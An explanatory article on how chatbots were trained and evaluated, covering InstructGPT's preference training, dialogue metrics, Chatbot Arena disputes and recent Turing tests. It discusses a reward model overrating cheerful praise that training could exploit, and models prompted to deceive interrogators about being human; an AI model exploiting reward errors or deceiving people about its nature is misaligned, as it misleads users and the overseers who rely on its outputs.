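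LaMDA still had other faults. It might repeatedly promise to answer a question later, try to end a conversation too early, or invent details about the user. It scored higher for interesting replies than the crowd workers who served as the human comparison, but Thoppilan and colleagues warn that these workers had little training and no incentive to write well. The test also gave the model at most three turns of conversation, so it provides little evidence about consistency over a long exchange.

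In a separate experiment, researchers had LaMDA play Mount Everest by adding one greeting to the input: "Hi, I'm Mount Everest. What would you like to know about me?" The fine-tuned model stayed in the role in 91% of its messages, and 65% of its messages were helpful. Without fine-tuning, the model stayed in the role in 85% of its messages, but only 18% were helpful. By this time, a developer could give a large model a character with a short greeting, but making it useful took further training.

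### GPT-3 and the general language model

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, it could attempt many tasks, such as translating a letter or summarizing a report, from instructions and examples in its input. GPT-3 was not specifically a chatbot, but a user could hold a conversation with it by writing a line that introduced a helpful assistant, adding a question and leaving the assistant's answer blank. The model would then continue the text as that assistant.

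Until about 2020, researchers mostly built separate systems for casual chat and for tasks such as booking a restaurant, as Wang, Wang and colleagues explain in *A Survey of the Evolution of Language Model-Based Dialogue Systems* (2023). Large language models could do both, which blurred the line between a dialogue model and a language model.

But GPT-3 often failed to do what users asked because, like any pretrained model, it continued the text rather than answering it. After the request "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", a web page might continue with a complaint from someone else who hates their job. A larger model may predict such continuations better without becoming more likely to help. Good examples in the prompt make a helpful continuation more likely, but the user has to know how to write them.

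### Preference training, step by step

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to follow requests directly and called the result InstructGPT. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers had already applied to simulated robots, video games and text summaries. With the help of 40 contractors, they applied it to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers submitted.

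The contractors first wrote demonstrations, which are good answers to prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts, many of them paired with demonstrations, so that it learned to imitate a helpful writer.

Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts in all. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a single number, r. For each pair, training reduces the loss

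loss = −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley-Terry model that Chatbot Arena uses for its ratings, on a different scale.

Suppose one answer to the career question lists five sensible ideas and another only adds more questions. The contractor prefers the list, but the reward model initially scores it 0.4 and the other answer 1.2. The difference is −0.8, which gives the contractor's choice a probability of only 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. Training adjusts the network to raise the list's score and lower the other. If the scores become 1.2 and 0.4, the probability rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.37. Further training would still widen the gap, but with smaller adjustments, because the scores are now in the right order.

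In the last step, the language model writes answers to about 31,000 further prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No person has to write or rank these answers. The quantity to maximize is

reward − β × log(p_new / p_original)

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training assigns to its answer, p_original is the probability that the model assigned to the same answer before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

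The penalty is necessary because the reward model only approximates the contractors' judgement. Suppose it overrates answers full of cheerful praise, and gives one of them a reward of 2.0 but the list of ideas only 1.2. If the new model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write the praise, a β of 0.2 produces a penalty of 1.38, which leaves 0.62. If it is only four times as likely to write the list, the penalty is 0.28, which leaves 0.92. The list now scores higher, so training is less likely to exploit the reward model's mistake.

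Ouyang and colleagues found that preference training made their model worse at some standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation, but they largely avoided the loss by mixing in some ordinary pretraining. Preference training can also affect the variety and style of a model's writing. It is still presented as a standard stage in building a chatbot in Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 textbook.

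### A small model preferred to a large one

In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. On tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only information from the given text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

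The contractors who judged the answers had also produced the training data, but other contractors, who had produced none of it, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This suggests that InstructGPT hadn't simply learned the first group's personal tastes. A more important limitation is that the result concerns answers to requests. Only 8.4% of the customers' prompts in the ranking data were chat, so the result doesn't show that the small model could remember a long conversation better.

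Preference training did not make small models better than large ones at every task. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could remove offensive words from a sentence when told to. GPT-3's accuracy rose from about 1% in its two smallest versions to 38.5% in its largest, while the accuracy of InstructGPT, which had preference training, rose from about 2% to 35.6%. The large untuned model was far better than the small tuned one, and preference training made no clear difference at the largest size. Preference training seems to make a model more likely to use the abilities it has, but some abilities appear only in large models.

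### Scale, data and preference training

The evidence that scale helped is strongest for sensible replies, since both Google teams found that larger models did better. BlenderBot provides the best evidence that the choice of conversational data mattered, because fine-tuning made the same pretrained model much more engaging once its replies were long enough. Ouyang and colleagues' results make it possible to separate the effects of demonstrations and preferences on instruction following. Contractors preferred the final InstructGPT to a model trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time. The kind of instruction data also mattered, as versions of GPT-3 tuned on collections of academic language tasks won fewer than a third of their comparisons with the demonstration-trained model.

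The Transformer's own contribution to the improvement since 2015 is harder to determine, because Meena also had far more data, more parameters and a longer input than the film-subtitle model, and its developers did not train an LSTM of similar size on the same conversations. The gains from different studies also cannot be added up, because SSA scores, preferences between conversations and preferences between answers have no common unit.

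### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free public chat website on 30 November 2022. Wang and colleagues trace its development from GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3, through InstructGPT to further training on conversations. OpenAI did not publish the model's size, its full training data, or versions of it with one stage of training left out. We therefore cannot tell from public evidence how much of its conversational ability came from a better pretrained model, the added conversations, or preference training.

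The public could test BlenderBot, but Google had never released Meena. *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022) therefore had to use BlenderBot instead, which took about 30 seconds to produce each reply on the researchers' own computer.

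## Which scores of dialogue quality can be trusted?

Having people judge thousands of replies takes time and money, so researchers have long wanted a program to do it. After 2015 many borrowed BLEU and ROUGE, which compare a program's text with one written by a person. Neither score works well for open conversation. Researchers have since tried networks trained on human ratings, stricter procedures for crowd workers, language models as judges, and public votes. These methods agree with people far better on average than on individual replies.

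### Counting shared words

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the words and short word sequences in a reply also occur in a reference reply, usually the one a person gave at that point in the dialogue. BLEU-2 counts single words and pairs, and BLEU-4 counts sequences of up to four words. Replies shorter than the reference lose points. ROUGE-L, which comes from automatic summarization, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

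*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one speaker suggests seeing a movie and the reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." The first reply in the table below is the paper's example of a reasonable answer from a model. The second is invented and makes no sense as a reason to refuse a movie.

| Reply | Words shared | Pairs shared | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
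|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| "Nah, I hate active stuff." | 5 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

For the second reply, BLEU-2 takes the square root of 5/5 × 2/4, which is 0.71, and multiplies it by a brevity penalty of 0.45, giving a score of 0.32. The good reply scores zero because it accepts the invitation, while the reference declines it. This problem arises less often in translation, since most good translations of a sentence share many words.

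To find out how much this matters, Liu and colleagues asked 25 volunteers from their computer science department to rate replies to 20 Twitter conversations and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of technical help chats. For each conversation, the volunteers rated one random reply, three from programs and one from a person on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers left out two volunteers who agreed too little with the others. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

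| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| One half of the volunteers against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The volunteers agreed closely with one another, so the weak correlations come from the automatic scores. None of these scores had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings on the Ubuntu chats. On Twitter, the correlation for BLEU-2 fell to 0.20 once the researchers removed punctuation and common words such as "the", which hardly affect the meaning. BLEU-4 was almost useless by itself, because only four replies scored above one billionth.

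Liu and colleagues also tested scores that give credit for words with similar meanings. Their correlation with human ratings was about 0.2 on Twitter and again not significant on Ubuntu, although some chatbots' scores had differed by statistically significant margins. A researcher who relied on these scores could have reported a clear improvement that people would not have noticed. The study covers only 100 replies from each source, with one reference for each conversation. BLEU may do better with several references, or in narrow tasks where good answers resemble one another.

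### Training a program on human ratings

Several of the same researchers then trained a network to predict the ratings themselves. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, collected crowd workers' ratings of 4,104 Twitter replies and used them to build a scoring program called ADEM. A recurrent network turns the conversation, the reference reply and the candidate reply into lists of numbers, c, r and x. The program then computes

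score = (c · Mx + r · Nx − α) / β

where M and N are tables of weights that it learns from the ratings, and α and β are constants that bring the result into the range from 1 to 5. A candidate scores well if its numbers fit those of the conversation and the reference, so it does not have to repeat any of the reference's words.

On 616 replies held out from training, ADEM's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.44, compared with 0.12 for BLEU-2. ADEM's scores still accounted for only about 19% of the variation in the ratings. They also tended toward the middle of the scale, because ADEM's training penalized large errors heavily. For example, when someone asked whether the oysters had been worth the wait, the human rater gave the reply "they were!" a 5, and ADEM gave it about 3.1.

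The correlation rose to 0.95 when Lowe and colleagues compared average scores for each source of replies. But there were only four sources (three programs and a group of people), and a high correlation is fairly easy to get with so few. When the researchers trained ADEM without the replies from one source and then tested it on that source, the correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. This is a serious weakness, because the main use for such a program would be to score a new chatbot.

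ADEM's scores also reflect its raters' preferences. Lowe and colleagues point out that people often give high marks to generic replies, which suit many conversations. Training a chatbot to score well on ADEM might therefore bring back the generic "I don't know" replies of 2015.

### Consistent ratings from crowd workers

Human ratings can also be unreliable. The organizers of ConvAI2, a chatbot competition, discarded their ratings of live conversations because many of the chats were senseless, offensive or against the instructions. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022) presents a procedure for detecting careless raters.

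Each worker talked to six chatbots in random order, sending each at least ten messages. After each conversation, the worker rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with seven statements, for example that the chatbot was fun, consistent or repetitive. One of the six was a decoy that answered with random lines in which some words had been replaced. The researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who did not mark the decoy clearly lower than the rest, which removed 31% of the workers in a first run and 44% in a second. They also adjusted for some people giving higher marks than others.

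The two runs ranked ten systems almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97 between the overall scores. The systems ranged from poor to fairly good, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Individual workers agreed less, and the correlation between two workers was most often 0.6 to 0.7. When Ji and colleagues tested each pair of systems for a significant difference, the two runs agreed for 82% of pairs. The method can therefore reliably separate a good chatbot from a bad one, but a repeat run may give a different result for two chatbots of similar quality.

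BLEU-4 had a correlation of −0.88 with the human scores for the same systems, so the chatbots that people liked best tended to get the lowest BLEU-4 scores. Ji and colleagues also found that written profiles did not generally improve conversation, which fits the small and uncertain gain in consistency from the 2018 Persona-Chat experiment.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that compares or scores the answers of other models. The researcher gives it a user's request, two answers and an instruction such as "choose the more helpful answer", and repeats this for hundreds of requests. The judge needs no reference reply, so it can accept an answer that nobody anticipated.

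The judge may prefer whichever answer comes first. If it picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a developer who always puts their own model first would report a 60% win rate against an equal rival, which corresponds to a lead of 70 rating points. To prevent this, researchers can run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and count a tie if the verdict changes. The judge may also favour longer answers or answers that resemble its own writing. Swapping the order does not correct these biases, because they do not depend on position. Researchers can instead correct statistically for length and use judges from several developers.

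A judge can make many mistakes and still rank two systems correctly. Suppose people prefer system A for 60% of requests, and the judge agrees with them on 70% of requests, whichever system they chose. It will then pick A 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the time. Over 5,000 requests, A would almost certainly come out ahead, even though 30% of the verdicts were wrong. A high correlation between rankings is therefore weak evidence that individual verdicts are right. The best-known example of such a correlation comes from ArenaHard, a test of 500 difficult requests from Chatbot Arena that uses an LLM judge. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites a correlation of 98.6% between ArenaHard's results and the human ranking on the site.

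Other recent evidence is less favourable to LLM judges. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) compared LLM judges' preferences with more concrete tests of whether models behave as they should, and found no correlation. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found a worrying bias in the evaluation of answers with factual errors. People may share this weakness, so an LLM judge that agrees with them may still be wrong.

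According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the company behind Chatbot Arena launched an automatic ranking called AutoEvals on 30 July 2026. It uses reward models, like those in preference training, based on millions of the site's votes. AutoEvals resembles ADEM but uses far more data and doesn't need a reference reply. A network that learns from votes can also learn to reward length or formatting if those features win votes.

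### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, the public site that rates models by blind votes, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described the site in *Chatbot Arena*, when it had over 240,000 votes. Arena (2026) now claims more than 82 million.

The site's great advantage is that visitors bring new requests every day, so developers cannot simply memorize a fixed list of questions. But the requests reflect the visitors' interests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* mentions a sample of 33,000 conversations that contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. Some requests are also repeated. Of the December 2024 requests that the researchers could examine, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. The mix also changes over longer periods. Languages other than English grew from 24% of requests in April 2023 to 44% in January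 2025.

These changes can distort the ratings of models that have left the site. When two models were never compared directly, the rating formula estimates their relative strength from their results against shared opponents. That estimate may be wrong if model A was compared with model B mainly on English questions, and B with model C mainly on programming tasks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired.

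### Private testing

The most serious charge in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is that companies could test several versions of a model on the site, release the best and leave the other scores unpublished. Meta tested 27 versions without publishing their scores before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested 10 between January and March. Several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which also enters models on the site, so they had an interest in the outcome.

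Choosing the highest-rated of several versions inflates its rating even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company enters ten identical versions, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the ten will be about 15 points too high on average. If the company then releases this version and the site keeps collecting votes on it, the error will shrink to about 1.5 points once it has ten times as many votes. But if the versions differ in how much voters like them, the released one will keep its higher rating.

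The researchers tested this by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so these results mostly show how uncertain the ranks were. The team's simulation is also hard to rely on, because the paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

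Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It also wrote that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that helping developers find their best model is useful. The last point is reasonable if the version that wins votes is also the best one to use, but if it wins because its answers are longer or more cheerful, private testing helps the company select for length or cheerfulness.

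The software developer Simon Willison thought the operators' first public response had missed the main point. In his view, companies that can try dozens of versions and hide the weaker scores have a strong incentive to tailor their models to the leaderboard. The public also loses useful information about how well those companies are doing.

### Unequal access to data

Companies receive the requests that Arena's visitors send to their models, and they can use them for training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7%. It counts fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Arena objected to a claim that open-source models made up only 8.8%, because this left out open-weight models such as Llama. It put the share of all open models at 40.9%, which is close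 to the 38.6% obtained by adding the paper's figures for open-weight and open-source models.

To test how much Arena data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of training text. On ArenaHard, it won 23.5% of its comparisons with a Llama model when the mixture had no Arena data, 42.7% when 30% of the mixture was Arena data, and 49.9% when 70% was. The full rise equals about 200 points on the rating scale. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not improve, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an LLM judge and no human votes, so the gain might not carry over to the site itself. The experiment is still good evidence that training can raise a model's scores from this kind of judge without making the model more knowledgeable.

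Arena promised to label retired models. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. It did not adopt the researchers' proposals to publish every private score and to limit companies to about three versions at a time. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records that in July 2025 the operators strengthened two filters. One limits heavily repeated requests and removes about 10% of votes, and the other discards conversations in which users try to find out a model's name. The operators also gave more weight to comparisons between models that had been paired less often. Arena has since added a range to each model's rank, from the best to the worst position that the margins of error allow.

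### Adjusting for length and formatting

Judges had preferred BlenderBot partly because it wrote longer replies, and voters on Chatbot Arena also favour length. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the operators try to separate this from the content of an answer. They add four measurements to the rating formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ_1 z_1 + γ_2 z_2 + γ_3 z_3 + γ_4 z_4)

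Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. The z values measure how the two answers differ in length, headings, bold text and lists, and each γ measures how strongly one of these differences affects votes. The length difference is first calculated as (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), so a gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. The program then rescales the differences so that their effects can be compared.

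Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, while none of the other three exceeded 0.031. If two models are equally strong and one answer is longer by one unit on the rescaled measure, the longer answer should win 56% of the time. This is the same as a lead of 43 rating points. The adjustment moved several models a long way in August 2024:

| Model | Overall rank | After adjustment | Rank on hard requests | After adjustment |
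|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

Grok-2 mini and GPT-4o mini evidently owed part of their high rank to long, well-formatted answers. But the adjustment can overcorrect. A model that explains a solution step by step writes a longer answer that may also be better, and the formula could attribute part of that advantage to length. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and said it hoped to run randomized trials.

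The operators can adjust only for features they measure. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and the emotional tone of answers to the adjustment after newer models began to sound more expressive. Scale AI, which runs a rival voting site, adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

### Evaluation in 2015 and 2025

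In *NLG Evaluation 2025 vs 2015*, Ehud Reiter looks back on ten years of evaluating computer-written text, a field he has long worked in. Most researchers in 2015 relied on BLEU and ROUGE, although studies had already shown that these scores were poor predictors of how useful a text was. One senior researcher told him that the numbers didn't mean much but made it easier to publish papers and win grants. Reiter thinks LLM judges are much better when used carefully, and often of some value in predicting usefulness.

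He also sees progress in human evaluation. In 2015, crowd workers typically gave an overall score or preference, often without much care. The best studies in 2025 asked subject experts to mark each mistake in a text, which makes the results less subjective and shows developers what to fix.

Reiter found much less progress in replication. Researchers now understand why replication matters, but in his experience most do not help others repeat their experiments. Ji and colleagues' second run is an exception. A model can also win most of its comparisons without helping people in practice, and Reiter knows of very few studies that measure such effects, for example whether patients make better decisions after reading a computer-written report.

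He believes that commercial pressure has become worse, and suspects that large developers promote tests on which their own models do well. This is one experienced researcher's opinion, and he gives no measurements to support it. But money has become more important in evaluation since he wrote. In January 2026, LMArena (2026) announced a valuation of $1.7 billion and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations. By June, LMArena's paid evaluation service had annualized revenue of $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). LMArena therefore earns money from the industry whose products it ranks, which is a conflict of interest but does not prove that any ranking is biased.

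### One conversation, one system and a ranking

The best evidence of the quality of a single conversation is its transcript. A reader can see that a chatbot claimed to be a lawyer and then a doctor, and an expert can identify a false statement about medicine. A vote shows only which answer one visitor preferred. BLEU and ADEM scores are too unreliable to show whether a particular reply was good, and an LLM judge's verdict needs checking if much depends on it.

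To assess one system, researchers need many conversations and a way to filter out careless raters. Averages are much more stable than single ratings because random errors partly cancel out, but shared biases remain. If every rater likes long answers, a long-winded chatbot will come out ahead more reliably with a thousand ratings than with ten. An average also applies only to the kind of conversation tested, so researchers cannot use ratings of ten-message small talk to establish how a chatbot will behave after a month of daily use.

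Arena's votes can show which of two models its visitors prefer on their own requests, if the margins of error do not overlap. An LLM judge can often produce a similar ranking for less money, especially when the models differ widely. Neither method can establish which model is more accurate, because both the visitor and the judge may be unable to tell whether an answer is correct.

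## How close is chatbot conversation to human conversation?

The Turing test compares a chatbot directly with a person, whereas votes on Chatbot Arena show only which of two chatbots visitors prefer. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a three-player game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two witnesses, one human and one machine, who each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person.

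Many later tests used a simpler version with a single witness, either a person or a machine. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found that participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time in this version, but judged real people to be human more often. In the three-player game, the interrogator must decide which of two witnesses is human, so a machine that wins half its games does as well as the people it plays against.

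### Five-minute games

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) analysed 1,023 such games from two studies whose hypotheses they had registered in advance. The players were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator saw both conversations side by side and had five minutes to question the witnesses. A typical conversation contained eight messages. The table shows how often interrogators mistook the machine for the human.

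| Machine | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a control. A machine could win 50% of the time because it imitates people perfectly, or because the interrogators aren't paying attention and guess. The interrogators picked the person over ELIZA 77% of the time, so most of them must have been able to tell a person from a weak chatbot. Some who chose ELIZA had a reason, such as one who thought an AI would not be so rude.

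Jones and Bergen told all the language models that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. They also gave the models recent news and facts that the human players would know, such as how much the study paid. The persona prompt also told the model to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier study, then tested it on new players. The 73% therefore isn't just the luckiest result of many attempts, but an ordinary prompt would probably do worse.

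GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games without the persona and 73% with it, so the test measures how well someone has told the model whom to imitate as well as what the model can do. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that a developer could build the same behaviour into a model by fine-tuning. This fairly defends the claim that these systems can pass. But the result also shows that GPT-4.5 could not work out by itself how to seem human, as Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The human witnesses had no persona, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have matched the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

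The interrogators' questions suited this persona. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they mentioned a witness's writing style most often. Verdicts based on a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, because a language model can often answer questions that a person can't. To win, a model has to withhold some correct answers, while most users want a chatbot to provide them.

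### Longer games

Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with 205 online workers and games of exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 over the person as the human in 59% of 150 games, Llama in 56% of 151 and ELIZA in 17% of 95. ELIZA's result was clearly below chance, GPT-5's was only marginally above it, and Llama's could have been due to chance.

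The ELIZA games give a rough upper limit on how many interrogators guessed. If everyone who chose ELIZA as the human was guessing, then about 34% of interrogators guessed, since guessers are right half the time. If the same share guessed in Llama's games, the remaining interrogators still chose Llama about 58% of the time, so inattention cannot explain why Llama passed.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, reached the opposite result with an older model, GPT-4-Turbo. They ran the test in person at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with no time limit. The interrogator sat alone with two laptops, one for each witness, and labelled each "human" or "computer" when ready to decide. Only one of 37 interrogators mistook the model for the person. If they had all been guessing, the chance of so few mistakes would have been less than one in a billion.

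Turing asked whether an interrogator would be wrong as often with a machine as in a game where a man pretends to be a woman. Temtsin and colleagues therefore also ran 37 games with a man imitating a woman. Interrogators correctly told the man from the woman in 16 of them (43%), so the men were far better at imitating women than GPT-4-Turbo was at imitating a person.

### A test in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a language model to fail in Finnish because there is much less Finnish than English to train on, and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. They tested ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026 with 36 people, who each acted as both a judge and a human respondent. Judges typed a question, saw one answer from a person and one from the model, and chose between them. They had to ask at least three questions but could ask as many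 as they liked, and the games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

In the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so those who decided were right 52% of the time. With so few games, the margin of error runs from about 35% to 68%, so a larger study might find that Finnish judges can detect the model somewhat more often than not. The researchers counted any result that did not differ significantly from chance as a pass, which is an easier standard to meet in a small study. They also did not include a weak chatbot like ELIZA as a control.

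Segersven and Henttonen's analysis of the judges' reasons shows that the judges weren't simply guessing. When judges relied on language, such as slang, grammar or typing errors, they were wrong more often than right. One judge asked what advice the respondents would give to their ten-year-old selves, and chose the answer with a missing comma and colloquial word forms, which Segersven and Henttonen give as an example of the cues that misled people. Questions about memories and feelings worked a little better, as did attempts to exploit known weaknesses of language models, but half of the judges began with language.

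The format also made the model's task easier in some respects. The model only had to answer questions, whereas in a free conversation it would also have had to ask them and change the subject. The program instructed it to write about as many words as the person had, which prevented long answers that might have given it away.

### Why do the results differ?

The tests differ in several ways at once:

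| Test | Model | Length of game | Judges | Machine chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 | Up to 5 minutes | US students and online workers | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 | 15 minutes | Online workers | 59% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No limit, median 12 minutes | People from one university | 3% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | No limit, 30 to 100 minutes | Finnish volunteers | 44%, with 8% undecided |

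Temtsin and colleagues suspect that other researchers' models passed because the time limits were short. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, because half of their own interrogators decided within about 12 minutes, and Jones and Bergen's longer games gave everyone more time than that. Only four of Temtsin and colleagues' 74 games ended within five minutes, and the interrogators were right in all four. They also describe another researcher's test, in which interrogators had only seven minutes but identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten.

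Among online workers, Llama's win rate fell from 65% in five-minute games to 56% in 15-minute games, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be due to chance, but together they suggest that interrogators judge somewhat better in longer games. The effect is far too small to explain the difference between 59% and 3%.

The judges' expertise is not a good explanation either. Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer scientists and philosophers, and Jones and Bergen found that knowledge of language models did not make interrogators more accurate. Shared background may matter more, since the San Diego students, who could ask about campus life or current slang, did better than the online workers against every machine. In New Zealand, GPT-4-Turbo had to pose as a student at the interrogators' university with no facts about it in the prompt, whereas Jones and Bergen's models had the current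 course schedule.

The prompts also differed in style. Temtsin and colleagues asked for formal language but frequent grammatical errors, an odd combination for a chat between students. They also told the model to pause before answering, which a language model cannot do unless a program delays its replies. Jones and Bergen used such a program. Their persona prompt raised the same models' win rates by 18 to 37 percentage points, so a poor prompt could explain much of the difference.

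GPT-4-Turbo therefore most likely failed because it was an older model with a less suitable prompt. None of these studies tested one model with both prompts and the same interrogators, so the separate effects of model and prompt remain unknown. In Finland, Segersven and Henttonen had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own prompt from the instructions given to human players. It could apparently write a prompt that made it seem human well enough for this game, whereas GPT-4.5 had needed a persona written by researchers.

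A model that passes one test may still be unconvincing as a member of another group. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the facts and the slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Speech also seems harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people heard recorded dialogues, some between people and some involving a speaking model, and classified 73% of them correctly. Nine AI models given the same recordings averaged 45%, and several labelled most of the dialogues as human. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group discussions involving 17 people and 19 language models, in which all the participants judged whether the others were human. People still sometimes mistook the models for humans.

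### One instruction over several turns

A model can pass for a person in 15 minutes of small talk without having to combine much of what the other person has said. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models combine information from different messages. They took tasks that models could do from a single message and spread the same information over several. The tasks included Python programming, database queries, school mathematics and document summaries.

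One of the mathematics problems is about a boy called Jay who is making snowballs. The table shows how the researchers split it into five messages and what a careful reader could work out after each one.

| Message | New information | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight | Nothing yet |
| 2 | The fight is with his sister | Nothing yet |
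| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | His speed, but not his goal |
| 4 | He wants 60 | 3 hours, if none melt |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours |

Two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, or eight an hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs 60/12 = 5 hours. A model that receives everything at once can do this calculation directly. When the problem is split across messages, the model may answer "3 hours" after the fourth message and then try to repair that answer by, for example, adding 1.2 hours to replace the 24 snowballs that melt in 3 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. This is wrong because snowballs also melt during the extra time, and the model would have done better to start the calculation again.

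Laban and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to play the user. It had all the pieces of an instruction and revealed at most one per turn. After the opening question, it chose whichever piece best fitted the conversation. The conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or the simulated user had nothing left to reveal. The researchers tested 15 models on 600 instructions, running each version ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations.

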